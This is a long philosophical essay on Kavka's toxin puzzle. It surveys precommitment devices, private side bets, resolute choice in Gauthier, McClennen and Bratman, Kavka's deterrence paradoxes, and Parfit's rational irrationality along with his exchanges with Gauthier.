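
Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and would like to get it for $16,000. Simply announcing that $16,000 is the limit won't persuade a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. (If the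 seller has meanwhile made a similar bet about not going below $19,000, there is no sale at all.)

The buyer is worse off for being free to pay $17,000 because the seller expects them to use that freedom. The toxin agent's freedom to refuse to drink hurts it for a similar reason, except that the agent itself expects to use the freedom.

Many of Schelling's examples are threats, and a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. The toxin agent has to drink after it has won, so it is closer to someone making a promise. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain if the prisoner could guarantee silence. In desperation, the prisoner could do something compromising in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it for blackmail. Companies make their promises credible through their legal "right" to be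 sued, without which few people would lend them money.

The house buyer's bet only works if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, as Schelling says, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. In the toxin puzzle, only the agent has to know about the penalty contract, because the billionaire's scanner detects the intention directly. If the billionaire relied on an interview instead, the agent would want to show the contract.

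Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is meant to influence another party, from nonstrategic precommitment, which guards against one's own later temptation. The house buyer's precommitment is strategic. Elster also discusses the traditional idea that people precommit when they are cool to prevent decisions they would make when heated. The toxin agent is an awkward case because it is just as cool in the afternoon as at midnight and doesn't need to influence anyone else.

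There is good evidence that people will pay to bind themselves against temptation. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, ran a three-week field experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Most were willing to give up substantial payments to set themselves incentives to stay sober. Drivers randomly assigned such incentives drank less during the day and saved 50% more, although their overall drinking did not change. The drivers wanted protection from a later change in their tastes, so their choices don't show that people would want to bind themselves in a toxin case, where tastes stay the same.

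### Timing, irreversibility and enforcement

Even a well-designed device must be in place before the midnight scan to win the money. An agent that signs a penalty contract at one in the morning will drink the toxin, but it did not intend to at midnight, so it ends up $10,000 worse off. It can't avoid this by planning at midnight to sign the contract an hour later, because by then it will have no reason to sign.

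The device must also be irreversible, at least until the time for drinking has passed. In the earlier example, a seller surprised the agent by offering to switch off its device for $5,000, and the agent finished with $994,000. If the agent had expected that offer, it would have known at midnight that it would accept it and not drink. It would then have been unable to form the intention, so it would not have received the million and would have wasted the $1,000 it paid for the device. Any foreseeable way out that costs less than $10,000 has this effect.

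Contracts are especially vulnerable to this problem because the parties can agree to cancel them. Schelling notes that the house seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The toxin agent could do the same with the political party. If the agent is about to drink, the party will receive nothing, so it gains by accepting $5,000 to cancel the contract. The agent also gains, because it pays $5,000 to avoid an illness it considers as bad as losing $10,000. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation, or dealing with an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

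The agent must believe at midnight that the penalty is likely enough to be enforced. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance of having to pay a $100,000 penalty, it expects refusal to cost $5,000, foresees that it will refuse, and wins nothing. If it is confident of enforcement at midnight and discovers in the morning that the contract is void, it keeps the million dollars and doesn't drink, though it could not have planned on that discovery.

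### Private side bets

An agent may be able to bind itself without a contract or a machine by making a private side bet, in which it promises itself that it will drink the toxin and stakes its trust in its own future promises. If it refuses to drink, it will find it harder to believe itself the next time it resolves to do something unpleasant.

In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, the psychiatrist Ainslie (2007) argues that people exercise willpower by treating a present choice as a test case for similar choices later. In one example, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to turn down a cigarette today. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Resisting seems worth the effort only if it might affect what she does later.

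Ainslie retells the toxin puzzle as a story about an actor who has to look terrified in a scene just before a toboggan run. The actor can't fake the fear, so they have to intend to go down the run, even though the director is happy to use a stuntman for the run itself. People in Ainslie's audiences sometimes suggest that an actor who backed out couldn't believe the same intention if the scene had to be reshot. If there will be no second take, Ainslie thinks the actor has to stake something wider, such as the credibility of all their intentions to face their fears.

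The penalty condition applies here too. Suppose the agent expects 20 later occasions on which keeping a resolution would be worth $5,000 each, and refusing the toxin would lower its chance of keeping each resolution by 20 percentage points. Refusing then costs 20 × $5,000 × 0.2 = $20,000, so the agent drinks. With only five such occasions, refusing costs $5,000, so the agent refuses.

An ideally rational agent may have no self-trust to lose. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) models people who are unsure of their willpower and remember their past motives imperfectly. These people judge themselves by their past actions, so one lapse can undermine later efforts. Bénabou and Tirole stress that this mechanism requires imperfect recall. An agent that knows its own decision rule and remembers its reasons learns nothing from refusing the toxin, because it already knew that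 it avoids pointless illness. It has no reason to doubt that it can stick to a diet, because a diet still has benefits to come when temptation arrives. Private side bets may therefore be available to ordinary forgetful people but not to the agents that decision theorists usually describe.

No outsider enforces a side bet, so the wording of Kavka's ban on "external incentives" seems to permit it. Beeminder, a company that sells commitment contracts, argues on its blog that there is no sharp line between a commitment device and an intention that would have consequences if one dropped it. That seems right for side bets. They add a penalty for refusing to drink, just as a fine does, and the wish to avoid that penalty is a reason to drink in Kavka's sense. An agent that won the million this way would not have shown that anyone can intend to do what they have no reason to do. To show that, it would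 have to form the intention knowing that whether to drink the toxin was the last decision it would ever face, so that it had no future self-trust to protect.

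## Resolving to drink without a device

An agent might still drink the toxin just because it had planned to, even with no contract or machine to make it drink and no need to protect its future trust in itself. If a rational agent can be resolute in this way, it can form the intention and end up with $990,000 without buying a device or rewriting itself.

Levy calls this the Rationalist Solution and considers it arguably the most popular approach to the puzzle among philosophers. It has to show that the agent has a reason to drink that outweighs a day's illness, even when the money is already in its account.

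### Gauthier on whole courses of action

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives the fullest argument that there is such a reason. Gauthier supposes that an agent aims for its life to go as well as possible. On the orthodox view, the agent should therefore always choose the act that will make its life go best from then on. Gauthier argues that an agent that deliberates this way will sometimes have a worse life than it could have had.

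His example, adapted from Hume, concerns two farmers, one whose crops will be ready next week and one whose crops will be ready in a fortnight. Each does better if they harvest together than alone. The second farmer will help next week only if they expect help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where a bad reputation won't follow, and doesn't care about the neighbour. Once the first harvest is in, the first farmer would gain nothing from the work of returning the help.

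The first farmer is a poor liar and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will persuade the neighbour. A farmer who deliberates in the orthodox way can't give one, because they know they will see no reason to keep it, and so both farmers harvest alone.

Gauthier rejects the argument that the first farmer has done as well as a rational person could, just as a person with no talent for deception has to do without its rewards. Unlike a lack of skill, being rational doesn't limit which acts a person can perform. A rational person chooses among the possible acts on the basis of reasons. If choosing well by those reasons leads to a worse life, Gauthier suspects a mistake about what the reasons are.

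Gauthier proposes that agents compare whole courses of action. Giving the assurance and then helping is better for the farmer than harvesting alone. Giving it and then not helping would be better still, and this could happen if the farmer changed their mind. But nobody can choose that course, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. The best course the farmer can choose therefore includes helping the neighbour, and Gauthier takes this to be a sufficient reason to help.

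It isn't obvious why the value of a whole course of action should settle what to do at the end of it. Gauthier answers that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On this view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would have better consequences at the time.

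An agent that deliberates in Gauthier's way considers only acts that are compatible with its earlier commitment. But it keeps the commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one. In the toxin case, an agent that finds the million in its account compares the $990,000 it will have after drinking with the $0 it would have had without the intention, and it drinks. If the scanner had missed the intention and the account were empty, drinking would leave the agent $10,000 worse off than if it had never committed itself, so it would refuse. (The same condition normally rules out carrying out a threat that has failed, as Gauthier recognises.)

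Gauthier disagrees with people who think it mad to drink. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He imagines that the agent could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in its mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as evidence of the intention, the million would be worth a miserable night as well as a day's illness. It would surely be better still to resolve to drink and avoid the miserable night.

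The couch example shows that making up one's mind would be the simplest way to win, which Kavka never denied, but it doesn't show that the agent can do it. The straps take away the morning's choice. An agent that has only made up its mind will still have to choose, and Kavka's argument is about what the agent can expect to choose then.

### What resolve would save

Edward McClennen's complaint about the cost of precommitments is also an argument for resolute choice, the subject of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to Levy, McClennen treats the difficulty facing the agent in the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem within one person, whose earlier and later selves could do well together if the later self cooperated.

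If the billionaire allowed binding devices and one cost $100,000, a sophisticated agent would buy it and finish with $890,000, while a resolute agent would not need it and would finish with $990,000. Kavka's actual contract forbids such devices, so the sophisticated agent gets nothing and the difference is $990,000.

A sophisticated agent can accept all these figures. Before midnight, it would be glad to be resolute if it could. But the saving is a reason to *be* resolute, and by the afternoon the agent already has that saving. It can then save another $10,000 by refusing to drink.

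Defenders of resolve sometimes argue that a rational agent should maximize its total payoff over the whole problem, not only the payoff still to come, but this doesn't by itself favor drinking. Once the million is in the account, refusing gives a total of $1,000,000 and drinking gives $990,000, so refusing still ranks higher. It ranks lower only if the agent limits the comparison to courses of action it could have planned from the start. Gauthier and McClennen have to justify this limit.

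A cheaper version of the offer makes their position more attractive. Suppose the agent can win the million just by intending at midnight to hand back one dollar the next afternoon. Kavka's argument still applies, because once the agent has the million, it will have no reason to hand back the dollar. Yet it seems absurd that a rational agent should lose $999,999 because it can't plan to give up a dollar.

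Most people could probably form this intention, but they would have ordinary motives for handing over the dollar, such as gratitude or a wish to keep their word. An agent without such motives would reason about the dollar as it does about the toxin. The example makes Kavka's conclusion harder to accept, but it does not reveal a false step in the argument.

A large prize can also make it rational to *try* to form the intention, even when success is unlikely. If the attempt costs $100 in time and effort, it is worth making if the chance of success is above about 1 in 9,900. But a good reason to try doesn't give the agent a reason to drink the next day, and an agent that sees this may have no chance of succeeding.

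### Levy's objections

The Rationalist Solution depends on what Levy calls the Rational Action Principle. According to this principle, if it is rational for an agent to intend to do something in circumstances it expects to arise, and those circumstances arise, then it is rational to do it, whatever the agent then prefers. Drinking the toxin is therefore rational because intending to drink it was rational, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

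The agent's reason to drink would then be backward-looking, like the reason to keep a promise, which comes from having made the promise rather than from any good that will follow. The obvious worry is that agents could create reasons out of nothing. Levy considers two arguments that a reason to intend to drink can still support drinking.

The first argument is that an agent that forms the intention makes a promise to itself, and so is obliged to drink. Levy replies that this obligation can't be moral, because the agent made the promise only to get rich and breaking it harms nobody. At most the agent has a practical obligation, based on its own interests. But those interests favor refusing, since the only remaining difference between drinking and refusing is a day of pain. Levy notes that Gauthier would not rely on self-promises either, since Gauthier denies that a rational agent must treat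 its past self as it would treat another person.

The second argument is Levy's reconstruction of Gauthier's position. In a shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Intending to drink and then drinking is better for the agent than doing neither, so it is in the agent's interest to follow that course.
2. The agent can follow it only if it intends to drink, and it can intend to drink only if it believes that it will.
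3. The agent can believe that it will act against its preferences only if it believes that doing so is in its interest.
4. The belief that drinking is in its interest is therefore an essential part of the course, and should last until the afternoon.
5. A rational agent that has reached this belief by reflection is right, so drinking is in its interest.

Levy's main objection is to step 4. The course may be better than doing neither, but it doesn't follow that drinking is better than refusing. Gauthier would reply that one should judge the drinking as part of its course and not compare it with refusing. Levy argues that this is inconsistent, because Gauthier calls the course rational on the grounds that it has a better outcome than the alternative course. By the same standard, drinking is rational only if it has a better outcome than the alternative *act*, and it doesn't. Levy concludes that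 a rational course of action can contain an irrational act.

Levy adds that Gauthier gives no explicit argument for treating acts differently from courses. This is a little harsh, since Gauthier does argue that an account on which rational deliberation seems to defeat its own aim is worse than one that avoids this result. But Levy can answer that an account may be useful to the people who accept it even if it is false. Gauthier agrees about ordinary beliefs. In a later essay that Levy quotes, Gauthier accepts that the benefits of believing one has a reason to drink do nothing to show that one has such a reason.

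The disagreement therefore depends on whether acts have a standard of their own, as beliefs do. A belief is true or false regardless of how useful it is to hold. Gauthier denies that acts have a comparable standard and thinks an act's rationality depends on the usefulness of the deliberation behind it. Levy's objection will seem decisive to anyone who thinks an act's own consequences provide such a standard, and question-begging to anyone who doesn't.

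### Temptation and the no-regret condition

Resolve looks more reasonable when it protects people from temptation. Bales and Handfield (2021) use the example of the Cookie Monster, who has resolved not to eat cookies. It would be absurd to call him irrational for keeping a resolution he made to help him resist that temptation. A good account of planning should explain why he can rationally stick to his plan, but it should not imply that people should drink toxins for no benefit.

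Michael Bratman tries to separate the two cases. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1999), he argues that people need fairly stable plans because they have limited time and attention for reasoning and must be able to predict their own actions in order to coordinate. But they can still choose when the time comes, and a plan that has lost its point may not be worth keeping.

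In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts recounts Bratman's example of temptation, in which Ann likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a good book to several beers and no book, but after the first beer she prefers a second. She knows this preference won't last and that after dinner she will again want to read.

Bratman thinks that Ann should have one beer and that the toxin agent should not drink the toxin. He derives both from a no-regret condition, which Holton divides into two parts in his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009). If the agent keeps to the plan, it must be glad of this when the plan is over, and if it abandons the plan, it must regret having done so.

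Ann meets both parts of the condition. Later in the evening, she will be glad if she stopped at one beer and will regret it if she had a second. The toxin agent meets neither part. If it drinks the toxin, it will be ill and know that it would have been just as rich without drinking. If it refuses, it will be healthy, have $1,000,000 and have nothing to regret.

| | Ann at dinner | The toxin agent |
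|---|---|---|
| **Sophisticated planner** | Can't plan on stopping at one beer | Can't intend to drink |
| **Resolute planner** | Stops at one beer | Intends to drink and then drinks |
| **Bratman's planner** | Stops at one beer | Should refuse, so shouldn't form the intention |

Bratman and Gauthier disagree about whether to drink the toxin because they compare drinking with different alternatives. Gauthier's agent asks whether it is better off than if it had never made the plan, and it is, because $990,000 is better than nothing. Bratman's agent asks whether it will be glad that it did not abandon the plan, and it won't be, because abandoning the plan would have left it with $1,000,000. The two comparisons give the same answer about Ann, at least by the preferences she has before and after dinner.

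Bratman explains why keeping a plan can be rational in the face of temptation, but his agent, like Kavka's, can't win the money by forming the intention to drink and dropping it later. Bratman accepts a "linking principle": an agent shouldn't form an intention that it now believes it should rationally revise when the time comes to act. Since the agent can foresee that it should refuse the toxin, it shouldn't intend to drink.

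Holton doubts that rational persistence always requires passing the no-regret test. In his example, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows lasting commitment to whichever he is with. All three recognise that he would do better to stick with one of them. But Yuri might be so contented that he would have no regrets whomever he ended up with, or so discontented that he would have regrets either way. In both cases he fails the test, even though it is rational for him to persist.

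Yuri's case shows that failing the test does not by itself make a plan irrational to keep, but it doesn't give the toxin agent a reason to drink. Yuri benefits from keeping his vows because everyone loses trust in him each time he breaks one. By the afternoon, the toxin agent has nothing more to gain from keeping its plan.

### Refusing to reconsider

Holton thinks a resolution helps people resist temptation mainly by keeping them from reopening the question. In a review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet explains that a resolution, on Holton's account, consists of an intention to do something and a further intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptation arrives.

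*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) distinguishes three things people may do with a resolution. They may *revise* it (change it), *reconsider* it (suspend it and decide again, even if they end up keeping it), or *rehearse* it (remind themselves of the resolution and the reasons for it without reopening the question). Holton compares suspending a resolution to removing the bolts on a sluice, because someone who only wanted to feel the force of the water may be unable to hold it back. Rehearsing is like inspecting the bolts without removing them, which is safe. On this view, willpower is largely the ability to rehearse a resolution without reconsidering it.

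Some of Holton's evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments on children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or get two by waiting for an adult to come in. Children became able to wait at about four or five, and almost all could by six. Mischel expected them to wait longer if they could see the reward for waiting, but they did much worse. Those who succeeded distracted themselves by covering their eyes, singing or making up games, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider.

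This supports Holton's view of how people resist temptation, but the children still had something to wait for, and refusing to reconsider helped them get it. An agent that avoids thinking about the toxin until after drinking it gets only an illness.

Temptation often changes people's judgements about what is best as well as their desires, so someone who keeps a resolution may seem to act against their own judgement. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton replies that it can be rational not to reconsider either what to do or what would be best. The person's judgement would change if they reconsidered, but they don't. Ann, for example, can finish her single beer without concluding that a second would be better.

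It is less clear whether this justifies drinking the toxin, and Ginet describes Holton's verdict as mixed. Holton accepts that an agent that reconsiders in the afternoon should decide not to drink. It is harder to say whether the agent should reconsider, because two sensible habits conflict. One is to reconsider a resolution when the reason for making it no longer applies, and the agent now has its money. The other is not to reconsider because of a temptation that one foresaw when making the resolution, and the agent foresaw this one.

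Some of Holton's remarks suggest that toxin cases are too strange and rare for anyone to need a habit of standing firm in them. This is a weak reason to go without the habit when the prize is so large. An agent with a 1% chance of getting the offer once in its life would gain an expected $9,900 from the habit, after allowing for the illness. Holton also recognizes that an agent that knows it lacks the habit probably can't form the resolution.

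Ginet suggests a better way to distinguish the toxin case from temptation. Someone who makes an ordinary resolution thinks at the time that a later change of judgement would be a mistake. Ann believes before dinner that she would be wrong to prefer the second beer, whereas the toxin agent believes at midnight that a later decision not to drink would be correct. Ginet concludes that Ann can rationally hope not to reconsider, but that the toxin agent can't.

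This explains why the agent has no reason to want to *drink*. But before midnight it has a $990,000 reason to hope that it is the kind of agent that won't reconsider, since otherwise it can't form the intention. Ginet says something close to this earlier in the review. The hope seems reasonable, even though the agent thinks the behaviour it hopes for would be a mistake.

Other philosophers question whether Holton's mechanism works even for ordinary temptation. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), the further intention not to give in is just as open to temptation as the original intention. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that add a further desire instead. The objection is even stronger in the toxin case, because the million dollars was the agent's reason both for intending to drink and for intending not to reconsider. Once the money arrives, the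 agent no longer has a reason to keep either intention.

Hinchman (2017) agrees with Holton that it can be rational to follow through on an intention that one would abandon if one deliberated again. His explanation, unlike Holton's, is that people who commit themselves to a course of action expect to be "swept along" by it, as participants in a story about what they are doing. However, in an earlier article that Levy quotes, Hinchman denies that anyone can intend to drink the toxin without ignorance, manifest irrationality or external measures.

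### An agent that always recalculates

Holton's account may suit people better than the agents of decision theory. Bratman argues that people need stable plans because their time, attention and self-knowledge are limited. An agent that follows CDT in its usual form compares the available acts each time it chooses, and it has no separate faculty of willpower to stop it from doing so.

Giving the agent limited time wouldn't change much. If thinking again cost it $50, the agent would still gain $9,950 by thinking again and refusing the toxin. It may not even need to think again, because it worked out the answer the night before and can remember it. To avoid acting on that answer, the agent would need a lock on its deliberation. Installing a lock before midnight would be self-modification, which resolve was supposed to make unnecessary. Holton makes a related complaint about strong forms of resolution,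 in which the agent is more like a machine locked into its plan than someone who still has a choice.

Gauthier's agent needs no device to make it drink. When it deliberates again in the afternoon, it rules out the options that are incompatible with its commitment, and so it decides to drink. The difficulty is that it may stop deliberating this way once it has the money.

*Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) argues that an agent who follows Gauthier's theory won't keep to a cooperative way of deliberating, and calls this the reversion problem. Gauthier tells agents to adopt whatever way of deliberating best serves their aims. In the farming example, this is the cooperative way until the neighbour has helped. After that, the orthodox way better serves the farmer's unchanged aims, so a farmer who applies Gauthier's test again will go back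 to it and not return the help. The neighbour can foresee this, so they won't help in the first place.

The same thing happens with the toxin. Before midnight, the agent does best by deliberating about whole courses of action. At 10 a.m., with the money in its account, it does best by considering only what is still to come, because not drinking will save it $10,000. If it expects to switch back, it can't intend at midnight to drink the toxin. Gauthier's theory, applied repeatedly, gives the same advice as the orthodox view it was meant to replace.

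Gauthier replied to MacIntosh in correspondence that an agent whose commitments revert doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others will know that its commitments are empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks the reply only describes what the agent needs. As long as the agent judges its ways of deliberating by the same unchanged aims, it will have a reason to switch back when circumstances change. It could avoid this by judging them this way only once, before midnight, but Gauthier would then have to explain why a rational agent should stop applying a test it still accepts.

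An agent can therefore resolve to drink if it already deliberates in Gauthier's way and will continue to do so. An agent that follows CDT would first have to adopt that way of deliberating, which means rewriting its decision rule. Gauthier would call this correcting a mistake about rationality, but the agent would still have to make the change before midnight.

MacIntosh also finds a conflict in any theory on which agents should do whatever serves their desires but should not intend acts that don't. On such a theory, an agent should give itself a profitable intention if it can, yet the resulting intention is irrational. Levy would see no contradiction here, because it can be rational to cause oneself to be irrational. On Levy's reading, Bratman similarly thinks that the toxin agent has a good reason to *cause* itself to have the intention, though not to intend to drink.

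MacIntosh proposes keeping the rule of doing what best serves one's desires, but changing the desires. In the farming example, the farmer would come to care more about keeping promises than about the original goals, and would then return the neighbour's help without any reason to switch back. An agent facing the toxin offer could similarly try, before midnight, to acquire a desire that only drinking would satisfy. If that desire were strong enough to outweigh the illness and lasted until the afternoon, the agent would most want to drink.

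## Changing one's own values or beliefs

An agent can become someone who would drink the toxin by changing its desires or its beliefs. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) calls cases in which an agent's preferences, beliefs or intentions affect what other people choose "paradoxical choice situations". The toxin offer is such a case, because the billionaire pays according to what the scanner finds in the agent's mind. An agent can therefore benefit from having different preferences or beliefs, even ones it currently considers mistaken.

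Kavka had already explored this idea, with much higher stakes, five years before he published the toxin puzzle.

### Three paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation expects the threat to work if it really intends to retaliate, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. It also knows that if its rival attacked anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent civilians and the extra fallout might destroy the human race.

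Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
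4. If the offence occurred anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka thought that few real situations meet these conditions, because bluffing usually works. But writers on nuclear strategy often claimed that only a real intention to retaliate would deter an attack.

Kavka adds a moral assumption. When a great deal of harm is at stake and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, an agent should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He includes this last condition so that even people who think deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong can accept the assumption. Three paradoxes follow.

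The first is that it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong. Forming the intention will probably prevent a catastrophe, and the agent will then never have to act on it. This contradicts the widely held principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because the only important effects of most intentions are the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also has "autonomous effects", which don't depend on anyone carrying it out. (The million dollars is an autonomous effect of intending to drink the toxin.)

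The second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, even though it would be right to do so. A good agent treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, and if it is also rational, it doesn't intend to act against them. A vengeful agent, who would punish an attacker whatever the cost to others, could easily form the intention.

The third paradox is that a good agent should try to corrupt itself if only a worse agent can have the intention that would avert the catastrophe.

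The same steps apply to the toxin offer, with self-interest in place of morality, so the agent has a motive to change how it sees its reasons. But the nation accepts a small chance of doing something terrible, while the toxin agent accepts that it will almost certainly be ill for a day if the change lasts.

### The future self as a retaliation agent

Strategists had suggested that a defender could make a threat more credible by giving control over the retaliation to someone or something else, usually people known to be eager to punish the offence or machines programmed to retaliate automatically. Kavka points out that the defender's own future self is a third kind of "retaliation-agent". A defender without such people or machines may have to become someone willing to retaliate.

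Of the three, only the future self can help directly in the toxin case, because the billionaire pays for the agent's own intention.

A good agent can't become willing to retaliate just by pledging to do so, since the second paradox rules this out. Kavka thinks the agent would have to start a process, such as a programme of re-education, that it hoped would change its beliefs, attitudes and values. The agent would be treating itself as an object for outside influences to shape. Kavka compares it to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the habits of more motivated classmates. The agent could instead try to become so irrational that its intentions no longer followed its reasons, but Kavka thinks this is less likely to succeed than changing its moral beliefs.

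One objection is that self-corruption would probably fail, so the defender would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that the defender can attempt self-corruption and still bluff if it fails, and that when the possible disaster is large enough, even a small extra chance of preventing it matters a great deal. The toxin agent can't fall back on bluffing, because a perfect scanner detects every bluff.

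The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a justified sacrifice of one's moral integrity makes no sense, because anyone justified in making it would be preserving their integrity. Kavka replies that this would be true if people could lose their virtue only by acting wrongly, but that they can also lose it by starting, for good reasons, a process that later makes them worse people. Similarly, the toxin agent could take a rational step that made it less rational.

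Kavka also considers an agent that is already partly corrupt and already intends to retaliate. This agent would be wrong to reform, because it would lose the intention that is preventing the disaster. Kavka suggests that the nuclear powers may be in this position.

A nation has a reason to keep its willingness to retaliate for as long as it has an enemy to deter. An agent that already had an odd desire to drink the toxin would have a $990,000 reason to keep that desire, but only until the scan at midnight. Immediately afterwards, it would have a $10,000 reason, at least by ordinary standards, to get rid of it.

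### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether a theory of rationality is flawed if it implies that people should make themselves irrational. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, according to which people have most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves.

In a story Parfit calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a robber breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot the owner's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold may not save anyone, because the robber might kill the whole family so they can't identify his car. The owner remembers reading Schelling's work on conflict and takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. The owner staggers around the room, telling the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." Threats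 and torture no longer have any effect, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit argues that it was rational for the owner to take the drug, but that what the owner does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". The case is a counterexample to the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to lose it. It would be irrational for the owner to recover their sanity while the robber is in the house, but their acts are still irrational.

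The toxin offer doesn't meet the conditions of even this principle. Before midnight, it would be rational for an agent to give itself a motive for drinking. But by the afternoon it would no longer be irrational to lose that motive, since losing it would save the agent $10,000. So someone who disagreed with Parfit about the robbery would need a further argument to show that drinking is rational.

Parfit's case of Kate, a writer, shows that rational irrationality doesn't require drugs. Kate's strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, and she sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. She accepts the Self-interest Theory, so she thinks this is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall. Her desire therefore benefits her even though it sometimes makes her act irrationally. For the toxin agent, the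 loss would be $10,000 and the gain $1,000,000.

Some useful dispositions may be available only to people who change their beliefs about rationality. Parfit imagines a world in which nobody can hide their intentions. People would make mutually beneficial agreements only with those who were going to keep their promises, so being trustworthy would be in each person's interest. If only people who believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them can be trustworthy, the Self-interest Theory implies that people should stop believing it and adopt a different theory.

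Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone should make themselves believe a different theory. He denies that this is an objection to the theory, because a theory can be true even if people are better off not believing it.

The Self-interest Theory may imply that people should adopt a different theory, such as one on which it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for oneself overall. This implication doesn't support the other theory. If the Self-interest Theory is true, keeping such a promise isn't rational, so the other theory is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it implies that people should acquire.

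Parfit does not accept the Self-interest Theory. Sauchelli explains in *Introduction to the Collection* that a later part of *Reasons and Persons* gives other arguments meant to be sufficient to reject it.

### Gauthier's answer

Gauthier thinks that an agent that needs to make itself irrational has the wrong standard of rationality. He imagines an objector, who he says might be Parfit, arguing that the agent should convince itself of the falsehood that it will have a good reason to drink. Gauthier finds no formal inconsistency in this, but he complains that it leaves the agent with "the task of outwitting her own rationality". He sees no reason to accept a self-defeating account of deliberation when his own is available.

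Gauthier admits, however, that his account doesn't completely avoid the problem. An agent that deliberates in his way can't sincerely make a threat that would be disastrous to carry out, even when it might benefit from making one. It would then have the same motive to make itself irrational that Parfit's householder has. If this motive shows that a standard is wrong, it counts against Gauthier's standard too. He can still argue that his account is self-defeating less often, but this advantage has to be weighed against any other problems with it.

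### Parfit's rejoinder

In 2001, Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* replied to an earlier version of Gauthier's view, on which an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have.

In Parfit's main example, two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out threats, in order to try to enslave the other. The second islander stays free by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the first islander forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. If the second islander acts on the new disposition and ignores the threat, both will die.

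Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's view, which differ about when it is rational to act on a disposition:

- **Version A:** when the agent acquired it because it reasonably expected its life to go better as a result.
- **Version B:** when the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made its life go better.
- **Version C:** when the agent has reason to believe that having it is making its life go better now.

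Gauthier moved from A to B, which no longer implies that the islander should die for the coconut. Parfit then changes the example so that the disposition once saved the islander's life. He adds that a rescue party has just landed, so an islander who gives up the coconut will soon be free. The table shows what each version supports, and adds the toxin offer for comparison:

| | Ignoring the fatal threat | Ignoring it if the disposition once saved one's life | Drinking the toxin after the money arrives |
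|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Version B** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Version C** | No | No | No |

The toxin offer has the same structure as the revised island case. The disposition has already brought a benefit that outweighs the harm of acting on it, and the agent would gain nothing more by doing so. So a version that supports drinking also supports dying over a coconut when rescuers are on the beach. Version C avoids this result, but an agent that accepts it again has no reason to drink in the afternoon.

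A defender of Gauthier could reply that drinking the toxin is more like keeping a promise than like ignoring a threat. Parfit grants that there is some appeal in standing by a disposition one has gained from if that disposition is trustworthiness. But he thinks Version C would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises too, since trustworthiness may benefit people while they negotiate an agreement but not when the time comes to keep it.

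The two also disagreed about the robbery. Gauthier argued that the owner's crazy acts were rational on any view, because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit replies with a case in which the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts aren't needed to convince him. The owner then burns some manuscripts out of a desire to preserve them. This achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational, because it results from a state that benefits the owner. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

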